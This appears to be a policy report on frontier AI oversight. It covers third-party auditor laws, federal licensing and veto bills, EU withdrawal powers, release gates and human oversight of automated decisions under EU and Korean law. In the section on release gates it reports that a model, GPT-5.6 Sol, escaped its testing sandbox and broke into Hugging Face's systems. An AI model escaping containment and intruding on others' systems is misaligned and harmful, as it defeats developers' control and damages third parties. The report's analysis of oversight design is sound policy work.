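Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories that can't find qualified evaluators may go without outside evaluation. That exception should matter less as more evaluation firms enter the market, provided the AI Office checks how hard each signatory looked. The Code's other exception, for models similar to one already judged safe, applies regardless of how many evaluators are available. A company could release ten models, each slightly more capable than the last, and argue each time that the new one was similar to its predecessor, even though the tenth was far more capable than the first.

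California has since tried to build up the profession before requiring anyone to use it. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as *independent verification organisations* (IVOs). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and specifies that no developer has to hire an IVO. The committee's July version would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, but the final law does not. The law does offer developers one incentive to get an audit, which is that a court can consider the fact that they had one if someone sues them over harm, although the audit doesn't settle the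 case.

### Licensed auditors in the federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and would require each large frontier developer to hire one within a year of enactment and every six months after that. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the IVO would also judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, so a developer that fully followed its own framework could still get a bad report if the framework's tests were undemanding.

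The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how this would work. The IVO would see unredacted material and report what it had examined, how, and what it couldn't assess. CAISI could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. An IVO might also have to issue a supplementary report if new information, such as an unexpected capability, undermined an earlier favourable finding. With only an annual audit, that finding could go uncorrected for months.

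Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced the full draft by December. But Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. They introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill still in committee.

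The FRONTIER Act separates the two kinds of check, with annual compliance audits for large developers and continuing assessments by licensed IVOs for "very large" ones, according to a summary on BillTrack50. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the revenue threshold for very large developers at $5 billion. The few people able to judge a frontier developer's precautions would therefore concentrate on the biggest companies. A start-up with little revenue and a dangerous model would escape the more demanding check, as it escapes California's safety-framework duty.

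### The race to the bottom

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) sets out the main argument against leaving audits to the market. A developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and will tend to prefer one that causes little trouble. Strict auditors therefore have to relax their standards or lose clients to lenient ones. Eventually, Bullock argues, only the uncertain prospect of being sued after a disaster would discourage developers from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor.

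Illinois bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but this doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to write a favorable report. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for ten more years. As the Act requires, the developer pays the same fee whatever this year's report contains. But if a critical report would lead the developer to choose someone else next year, writing it would cost the auditor $20 million in future fees.

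Bullock doesn't blame the drafting of the Illinois Act, but thinks the state lacks the capacity to run such a complex programme and notes that the Act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. The Great American AI Act draft would require CAISI to write rules on three matters:

- *Licensing.* An auditor that approved anything could lose its licence, and with it all its clients. In the example, the $20 million would then have to be weighed against the auditor's whole business.
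- *Conflicts of interest.* Auditors would have to follow conflict rules and be open about their funding, so CAISI could see which of them depended heavily on one developer.
- *Minimum requirements.* Auditors couldn't compete by leaving out the awkward parts of an audit.

These rules would make leniency riskier, but the developer would still choose its IVO. Anthropic's policy framework, which the California committee quotes, suggests government funding or a shared fund so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. A shared fund would only partly solve the problem if developers could still choose who got paid from it, so the regulator would probably have to assign the auditors as well.

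Supporters of IVOs see competition between verifiers as a strength. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* argues that competition would attract engineers from AI companies and insurance specialists, and that each verifier would build a track record. The essay traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Fathom, a group that sponsored SB 813, says competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a statute.

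They are right that a statute shouldn't fix one testing method, since tests quickly go out of date. Their argument about track records is weaker because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a lenient IVO approves a developer whose models have a 5 percent chance each year of causing one. After ten years, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) that no catastrophe has happened and the IVO's record looks perfect. CAISI would have to judge the audits directly, for instance by sending a second team to repeat some of them.

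Licensing also works only if someone acts on the findings. Bullock points out that under the draft, CAISI could penalise a developer for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records, but it isn't clear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's precautions inadequate. CAISI could refer the matter to the attorney general, who would need a violation to pursue. Bullock also doubts that the Commerce Department would prioritise the scheme under Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

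### The White House accord

The first companies to hire auditors under a national scheme will do so voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. In early December they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan lists the full set of commitments:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
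|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that keeps watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal standards that set a minimum for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee for a compliance review |

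The companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards have to be ready, so an auditor could start work without knowing what to check against. The standards are internal, so there could be six different sets. The list doesn't define who counts as an external auditor or give the auditor a right to see particular material. It sets no date for finishing the audit and doesn't commit the companies to publishing the results. The companies have promised only to "aim" to meet the deadline for the board meeting.

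The list includes none of the remedies for the race to the bottom. The accord could still be useful because it will create demand for auditors a year before Illinois does. If the companies disclose which auditors they hire and what those auditors examine, other governments will learn whether accounting firms or testing laboratories can do the audits.

### Government institutes

Government testers avoid the problem of fees because taxpayers fund them regardless of their findings. Their weakness is that they rely on companies to give them access voluntarily. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar commitments. No federal law requires any of these companies to take part. The June 2026 executive order added another voluntary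 programme, in which the National Security Agency leads tests of models' hacking abilities.

UK AISI also tests by agreement, and developers may be willing to give it a lot of access. For the July 2026 tests, the institute ran frontier models with the developers' misuse filters switched off. The Illinois Act gives auditors a legal right to the material they need to check compliance, which may not include access to a model without its filters. But a developer covered by the Act can't lawfully refuse an audit, whereas a developer could stop cooperating with UK AISI after an embarrassing result.

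An institute that depends on companies for access could become cautious about what it publishes, even if no company ever threatens it. A legal duty to provide access would remove the problem, but British ministers have so far rejected compulsory testing.

The Great American AI Act draft would move CAISI out of NIST, authorise $100 million a year for it and give it powers closer to a regulator's. Bullock wants this soon mainly because a government can't build technical expertise in days or months, so it needs to start before an emergency. However, developers may be less open with testers who work for the body that can fine them.

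### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees a company at one moment. METR has found that the length of tasks recent models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows roughly eightfold between annual audits. A developer could also train a powerful model and use it internally for months before the auditor returned. *Embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company throughout the year, could watch a training run as it happened and question staff before anyone had prepared a report.

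On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53 to put evaluators inside frontier developers operating under California law. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the bill in *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. With the lower threshold, the bill would cover many more models than SB 53 does. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also supports it.

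News reports differ on who the evaluators would be. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes them as third-party auditors, while *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (Focal News, 2026) calls them state evaluators. If a developer could choose and pay a private firm to supply the evaluators, those evaluators would have the same reason to be lenient as an Illinois auditor. State employees wouldn't have that incentive, but California would have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more.

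Anthropic has moved towards this idea over two years. In 2024 it wrote that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that it wasn't obvious what kind would work. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would include evaluators inside the laboratories. Anthropic would have to admit these evaluators itself, so its support suggests that the idea is workable, though it may find compliance easier than a smaller rival would.

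The SAFE AI Act draft would create a federal regulator that could employ embedded evaluators. Because of the draft's 18-month delay, the regulator might not begin this work until July 2028, even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027. The Great American AI Act could hinder California, because it would suspend for three years any state laws that specifically regulate model development.

Each evaluator who works inside a company is another person who could leak or steal a model. Evaluators who share an office with developers for years may also come to see problems as the developers do, or hope for a job at the company. To guard against this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each of its resident inspectors can stay at a power plant. An AI regulator could also rotate its evaluators, and bar them from joining the company for a period afterwards. These limits would make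 recruitment harder, since relatively few people understand frontier models well enough to do the work and many of them already work for the developers.

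## Powers to delay or block a release

Finding a dangerous capability can protect the public only if someone has the power to act on it. A *release gate* is a legal step that a developer must pass, or a waiting period it must observe, before releasing a model. China's filing system is a release gate for public chatbots. Elsewhere, release gates are mostly proposals, and governments rely on weaker powers.

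### Publication and early access

The weakest approach is to require developers to publish what they know. According to AEI, California, New York and Illinois built their frontier laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of the three laws lets officials delay or block a release. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only at release, so nobody outside the company has time to object beforehand. A developer could report that its new model is good at breaking into computer networks and release it the same day. The report might embarrass the company, and the attorney general could later penalize it for breaking its commitments.

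Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and officials who find a problem can warn the developer but can't block the release.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government compulsory access to a model for 21 days, with a penalty of at least $100,000 a day for refusing. Warner announced the bill on 21 July as part of a package that also covers data centres, consumer AI agents and help for displaced workers, according to The Framework (2026), a policy podcast.

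The minimum penalty is small for a frontier developer. If a new model would bring in $5 million a day, waiting 21 days would cost the company $105 million in sales, while refusing access for 21 days could cost as little as $2.1 million in penalties. The bill sets only a minimum, so the penalty could be much higher, but a company that expected the minimum would save money by refusing.

The bill also contains no veto. After the 21 days, a developer could release a model even if it had done alarmingly well on every hacking test. The government would at least know about the model beforehand and could warn hospitals and power companies to prepare.

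### What the European Commission can do

The EU doesn't approve models before release either, but the Commission can order changes to a model or take it off the market. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set out these powers, which the Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that the California company from the triage example has understated its model's hacking ability. The Office can demand documents, including test results. If these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must give the evaluators access, which can extend to the source code. The Office can also open an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

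If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a company that ignores one faces a fine. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company and can make any commitments the company offers legally binding.

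Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. The same maximum applies to withholding documents or refusing access, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by keeping investigators out.

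Proposed American penalties vary widely. A company with $10 billion in revenue that refused access for a whole year under the Secure AI Act could pay as little as $36.5 million, or about 0.4 percent of revenue. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, summarises the version introduced in July and gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to $365 million. Unlike the EU's penalty, that maximum doesn't grow with the company, so it would be a far greater threat to a start-up than to a large company.

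The main weakness of the EU's approach is that officials have no general power to delay a release until their questions are answered. They may have serious questions before the release, because developers must notify the Commission about a systemic-risk model and signatories of the Code of Practice also send a model report. Withdrawing a model after release works reasonably well if it runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off, but it works badly for an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because people keep the copies they already have.

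### June 2026: export law as a gate

The United States showed in June 2026 that a government can hold back a model without a law written for the purpose. According to a press release from Rep. Lieu's office, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down" Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Limits on foreign access can shut down a model because a company that can't quickly tell foreign users from American ones may have to close an online service to everyone.

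The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model. Such a request has no legal force, but it is harder to refuse when the government has just used export controls on a competitor.

Neither intervention restricted access to the models for long. By late July, UK AISI, a foreign government body, was running both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its hacking tests. By November, an independent tester was comparing two later versions of Fable.

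Critics called the episode licensing without a statute. Officials were in effect deciding which models could be released, but no law set a standard for developers to meet, a time limit for decisions or a way to appeal. Hashim and colleagues make a similar point when they describe a December bill to license frontier models as formalising the administration's current approach. The lack of a statute also hurts the government, because export law governs who receives a technology and is poorly suited to a model that is as dangerous in the United States as it is abroad.

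The strongest defence is that officials had little else to use. If a developer had been about to release a model that could cripple hospitals, few people would have wanted the Commerce Department to wait for Congress. That supports emergency powers, but it doesn't justify leaving the ordinary standards unwritten.

Delaying or blocking a model's public release also can't prevent harm the model causes during testing. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its sandbox during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a guaranteed way to shut down such AI systems.

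### Three bills with the power to block

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill would require developers above a compute threshold to put their models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The three main proposals of late 2026 give the job to the Commerce Department instead.

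Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The revision is a separate text from the FRONTIER Act that she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. On 2 December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the text of the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft, which they have not formally introduced. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

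The comparison below draws mainly on Hashim and colleagues.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill | Discussion draft | Revision of a July bill |
| Party of sponsors | Democratic | Both | Democratic |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) | Government evaluators inside the company | IVOs |
| Condition for release | Government approval | Meeting federal safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
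| How the government stops a model | It withholds approval | The Commerce Secretary blocks it | It can block a dangerous model |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The bills differ most in who has to act. Under MONITOR's licensing system, a developer can't release a model until the government approves it, while under a veto system the developer can release it unless the government blocks it. If officials examine a model for a month and remain unsure whether it could help somebody build a biological weapon, a licensing system keeps it off the market, but a system that requires officials to show danger probably allows its release.

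Licensing therefore gives more protection when the evidence is weak, which it often is. But it needs a realistic standard of proof. Testers who make 300 attacks without success can't rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, so an agency that approved only models "proven safe", Kevin Hassett's phrase from the spring, would approve none. Congress or the regulator would have to state how much remaining risk is acceptable.

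SAFE sets conditions and adds a veto. Models would have to meet standards written by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that still seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before public release, which closes the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, at least in part. (No gate can stop an accident that happens during the tests themselves.)

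SAFE also has an emergency power, which would start almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this as authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". During those 18 months, the Secretary could halt a model but would have no federal standards to judge it by and no evaluators of the kind the bill envisages, and would have to rely on voluntary tests or whatever the developer disclosed.

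FRONTIER gives developers the most freedom. Its July version let the Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including one in internal use, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, praised that version for letting Commerce step in only when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The newsletter argued that specialist verifiers can handle everything short of an emergency.

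Requiring a danger to be "imminent" is awkward when nobody outside the company has used the model yet. A model that can hack into power stations might sit harmlessly on a server for weeks, and the danger becomes imminent only when criminals get hold of it. By then it may be too late to act if the model is open-weight. FRONTIER's emergency power would be more useful if the law made clear that a planned release counts as part of the danger.

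Congress could also leave the final decision to a judge. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that under the draft Great American AI Act, from which FRONTIER grew, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous. A court would give the developer a fair hearing, but it would need to act within days and understand technical evidence that experts dispute.

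### When the evaluator is late

A gate needs enough people to operate it. Suppose five frontier developers each release four models a year and the government takes 21 days to test each one:

5 × 4 × 21 = 420 test-days a year

On average, 1.15 tests would be running at any time, so an agency with a single team could finish only 17 of the 20 tests in a year. By December it would be about 55 days behind, and a developer submitting a model then would wait that long for testing to begin.

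Two teams would be enough if releases were evenly spaced, but developers don't schedule them that way. If releases came at random and each test began immediately, three or more tests would be running about 11 percent of the time, or 40 days a year. With three teams, demand would exceed capacity only about 3 percent of the time. Three is a plausible number of teams, though people with the right skills may be hard to hire. More teams would be needed if the law also required tests before internal use, as SAFE does, because two tests for every release would double the average number running at once to 2.3.

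The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. If CAISI spent all of it on testing 20 releases a year, it would have $5 million for each, but it would also have to write guidelines and license IVOs.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on one blueprint for federal testing, argues that the blueprint's release gate binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The blueprint lets developers release a model if CAISI is late. The institute also questions the blueprint's reliance on a private testing industry that doesn't exist yet. It argues that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier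 laboratories.

The rule for missed deadlines is therefore as important as the test. Under a pure licensing system, the developer can't release the model until the agency approves it. Officials get blamed more for disasters than for delays, so they have little reason to hurry, and an understaffed agency could hold up every developer without deciding that any model was dangerous. The Secure AI Act would instead let the developer release the model after 21 days, even if testing was unfinished. A developer could exploit this by submitting a worrying model when it knew the agency was busy.

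American merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days, and may then go ahead unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court. An AI law could likewise set a fixed deadline that the agency can extend once if it gives specific reasons, such as a hacking result it needs to repeat. The extension would need its own limit, or a short-staffed agency would extend every test.

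### Delay and mistaken blocks

Requiring approval before release would delay useful models. At METR's four-month doubling time, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete grows by around 13 percent in 21 days. That is a modest delay, and if all frontier developers face it, none loses ground to another. A developer could also submit its model while finishing its own tests, so much of the wait would overlap with that testing.

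Delaying a model's release can reduce safety as well as sales. A model that helps criminals find software flaws also helps security teams find and fix them, and hospitals can't use it to secure their networks until it is released. A well-designed approval process would let the developer give trusted security teams early access while testing continued.

Testing errors are a bigger problem than delays. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency tests 200 models over ten years and 10 of them are dangerous. Its tests catch 80 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flag 10 percent of the safe ones. The agency would block 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so most of the developers it blocked would have a legitimate complaint, and it would still let 2 dangerous models through.

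This could still be worthwhile if each dangerous model might have caused a catastrophe and each mistaken block cost a few months' sales. It would not be worthwhile if blocks were permanent. After a bad result, it is usually better to test again with a different method, or to add safeguards and try again, as the EU's Code expects. Officials also shouldn't treat approval as proof of safety, and would need the power to reopen a decision after release.

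### Who gains from a gate

Market leaders may support rules that their rivals can't afford to follow, or try to weaken rules they expect to face anyway. Economists call this *regulatory capture* when the regulator ends up serving the industry. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023. This is grounds for suspicion, because licences would be valuable to the companies that held them if competitors couldn't get them.

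Recent lobbying, however, suggests that weak rules are a bigger worry than strict ones. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the draft would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. That would give developers only one regulator to persuade and could take tools away from other parts of government.

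The same headline highlights that the draft applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. This part of the criticism is weaker, because SB 53 and the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) use almost the same figures.

Exempting smaller companies reduces the risk that incumbents will use pre-release review against them. A supporter of the July FRONTIER Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praises it for covering only companies that spend substantially on AI research and development, so that small firms avoid the paperwork. Such an exemption doesn't help a well-funded newcomer with its first frontier model, which would have to pass the same review as the incumbents without their experience of dealing with officials. Public standards, written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would make it harder for an agency to favour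 the companies it knows best.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Legislators needn't reject a proposal because a company supports it, but they should check which powers the company has left out.

### Foreign and open-weight models

A US law that lets regulators delay or block a release can cover foreign companies that sell in the United States, just as the EU's rules cover American companies, but it can't stop a laboratory abroad from publishing a model's weights online. Critics can reasonably object that a strict law would hold back American products while leaving Americans exposed to equally dangerous foreign ones.

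The value of blocking a release depends on how far behind foreign models are. Suppose American officials block a model with exceptional hacking skills, and a foreign laboratory publishes an equally capable one six months later. Software companies could use those six months to find and fix the flaws that such a model would exploit. If the gap is only two weeks, the block achieves very little. Blocking a release can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but a government wastes the delay if it does nothing else to reduce the danger.

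Open-weight models also provide one of the best arguments for acting before release. A regulator that finds a flaw in a hosted model can order the developer to add a filter or shut the model down. With an open-weight model, anyone with a copy can remove the filter or keep using the model after a recall. A law could reasonably require a longer test before a developer publishes weights than before it opens a hosted service, because the developer can't take back published weights.

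### Federal gates and state laws

Congress can override state laws in the same field, which lawyers call *preemption*. Developers tend to want this because it spares them from following different rules in different states. The announcement of the July FRONTIER Act quotes Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praising uniform standards over a fifty-state patchwork.

The argument is fairly strong for release gates. If California and New York each ran a 21-day test, one after the other, a developer would wait six weeks to learn much the same thing twice. The argument is weaker for transparency and audits, because one safety framework can often satisfy several states.

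The main objection is that states have passed frontier laws and Congress hasn't. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the three-year suspension in the Great American AI Act draft targeted state laws on model development. Most state rules on particular uses would therefore presumably have survived. Even so, Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that, as written, its preemption made it do more harm than good. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft also drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

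The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. As the LessWrong essay describes it, the bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. On that description, the Illinois audit law would have survived because the governor had already signed it, but California's ASSURE Act, introduced in December, would have been at risk. ARI, an advocacy group, responded to the bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

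By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The sponsors of SAFE describe it as a minimum that states can add to. Maloy, the draft's only Republican sponsor, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

Preemption could still return as part of a deal. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A federal power to block models might be worth more than several state laws that only require publication. But if the override took effect at once and the federal duties took effect 18 months later, as most of SAFE's would, developers would have fewer obligations in the meantime than they have now.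 Congress could prevent that by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

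## Human oversight of decisions made with AI

A regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it can't check the millions of decisions people make with models already on sale. AI systems rank job applicants, score borrowers and flag benefit claims, and a mistake can deprive someone of a job, a loan or a month's rent. Legislators usually respond by requiring a person to oversee the system, but they have been much less interested in whether that person catches its mistakes.

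### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand, override and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. According to the consolidated text published by the European Commission, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Article 14 therefore doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

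The AI Act's duty on automation bias is mild. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning keeps users aware of the problem, even if they keep accepting bad advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility as split asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider has the explicit duty to raise awareness, but the deployer decides how many cases each employee must handle in a day.

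The deployer must also choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

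In the triage example, the hospital in Lyon would breach Article 26 if its nurse had no authority to change the order of patients. It is harder to say whether a nurse with ten seconds per patient has the "necessary support", because the article doesn't define that term.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each person catches 40 percent of false matches, one would let 60 percent through, and two working independently would let 36 percent through (0.6 × 0.6). In practice the second check would probably help less, because both people see the same blurry photograph and the same suggestion from the software.

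EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception removes the check where people may need it most. When police search recorded footage, Article 26 still bars them from making a legally harmful decision about someone based solely on the software's output.

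### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Years before the AI Act, Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gave people a related right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

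The word "solely" leaves a loophole. Green (2021) warned in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that an organisation could add a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends, and then argue that a person made the decision.

The CJEU, the EU's top court, made this harder in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual lending decisions.

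The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it wouldn't have the information. Under the ruling, a credit agency whose scores lenders rely on this heavily needs one of the three exceptions, even if a bank employee signs every refusal.

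The ruling does not specify how often a lender must depart from a score before it no longer draws strongly on it. A bank might respond by having staff overturn a few more recommendations each month. Green found similar advice in European guidance, which suggests that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. Such a standard would reward disagreement whether or not the reviewers were right.

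### South Korea's duty for high-impact AI

South Korea's AI law, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI systems to arrange for people to manage and supervise them, among other duties. High-impact systems are those that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in certain areas. These areas include hiring, loans, medical devices, student assessment and public services, according to CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

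South Korea's oversight requirements are unusually concrete. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a company must publish the names and contact details of the people who supervise its high-impact AI and keep its safety records for five years. The penalties are weak, however. The ministry can order a company to fix a failure, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations.

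According to Park (2026), in *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act*, the ministry's guidelines narrow the duty much further. They treat a company that uses hiring software as a "user" whom the law protects, and put the duties on the firms that develop or resell the software. The job applicant gets almost no protection. The guidelines also cover hiring only if it is fully automated, so a company could avoid the high-impact category by having a recruiter approve each rejection, even if the recruiter never disagrees with the software. Park sits on South Korea's national AI committee and has long criticised the law, but the committee also found in its action plan that the law's regulatory provisions lacked clarity and enforceability.

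### Three ways to oversee a system, and their costs

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect ("human in the loop"), or a supervisor can watch the system run and step in when something looks wrong ("human on the loop"). Or an organisation can let the system decide and review only the cases that people complain about.

Suppose a welfare office uses AI to decide 10,000 benefit claims a year. The working times below are invented.

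| | Approval of each decision | Supervision | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in EU law | Two-person check of some biometric matches | Power to intervene in or stop a high-risk system | Right to human intervention after some automated decisions |
| Staff time | 1,000 hours, at six minutes a claim | About 400 hours, at one day a week | 200 hours, if 2 percent of claimants complain and each review takes an hour |
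| Main weakness | Reviewers get tired and start approving everything | Individual mistakes are easy to miss | The harm has already happened |

Human approval suits decisions that are few and serious. It is unworkable for software that adjusts a power grid many times a second, where a supervisor who can stop the system is more useful. Park applies this distinction, proposing that the organisation making the final decision approve hiring or credit decisions, and that developers supervise safety systems so that they can act in an emergency.

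Later review costs little partly because most people never ask for it. If the AI gets 500 of the 10,000 claims wrong and only 200 people complain, at least 300 errors will stand, even if every complaint is justified and every review succeeds. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to complain, and that those who do may wait a long time for a remedy. Someone who has lost a month's benefits may miss a rent payment before the office corrects the mistake.

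### When a reviewer barely helps

Now suppose the welfare office pays for approval of every claim. The AI still gets 500 of the 10,000 wrong. The reviewers correct 200 of these, but they also wrongly overturn 190 of the 9,500 correct decisions:

500 − 200 + 190 = 490 errors

The office has used 1,000 hours to reduce errors by ten, or 100 hours per error. A manager who looked only at the 200 corrections would think the reviewers were doing well, as would a regulator who took the 390 overturned decisions as evidence of independent judgment.

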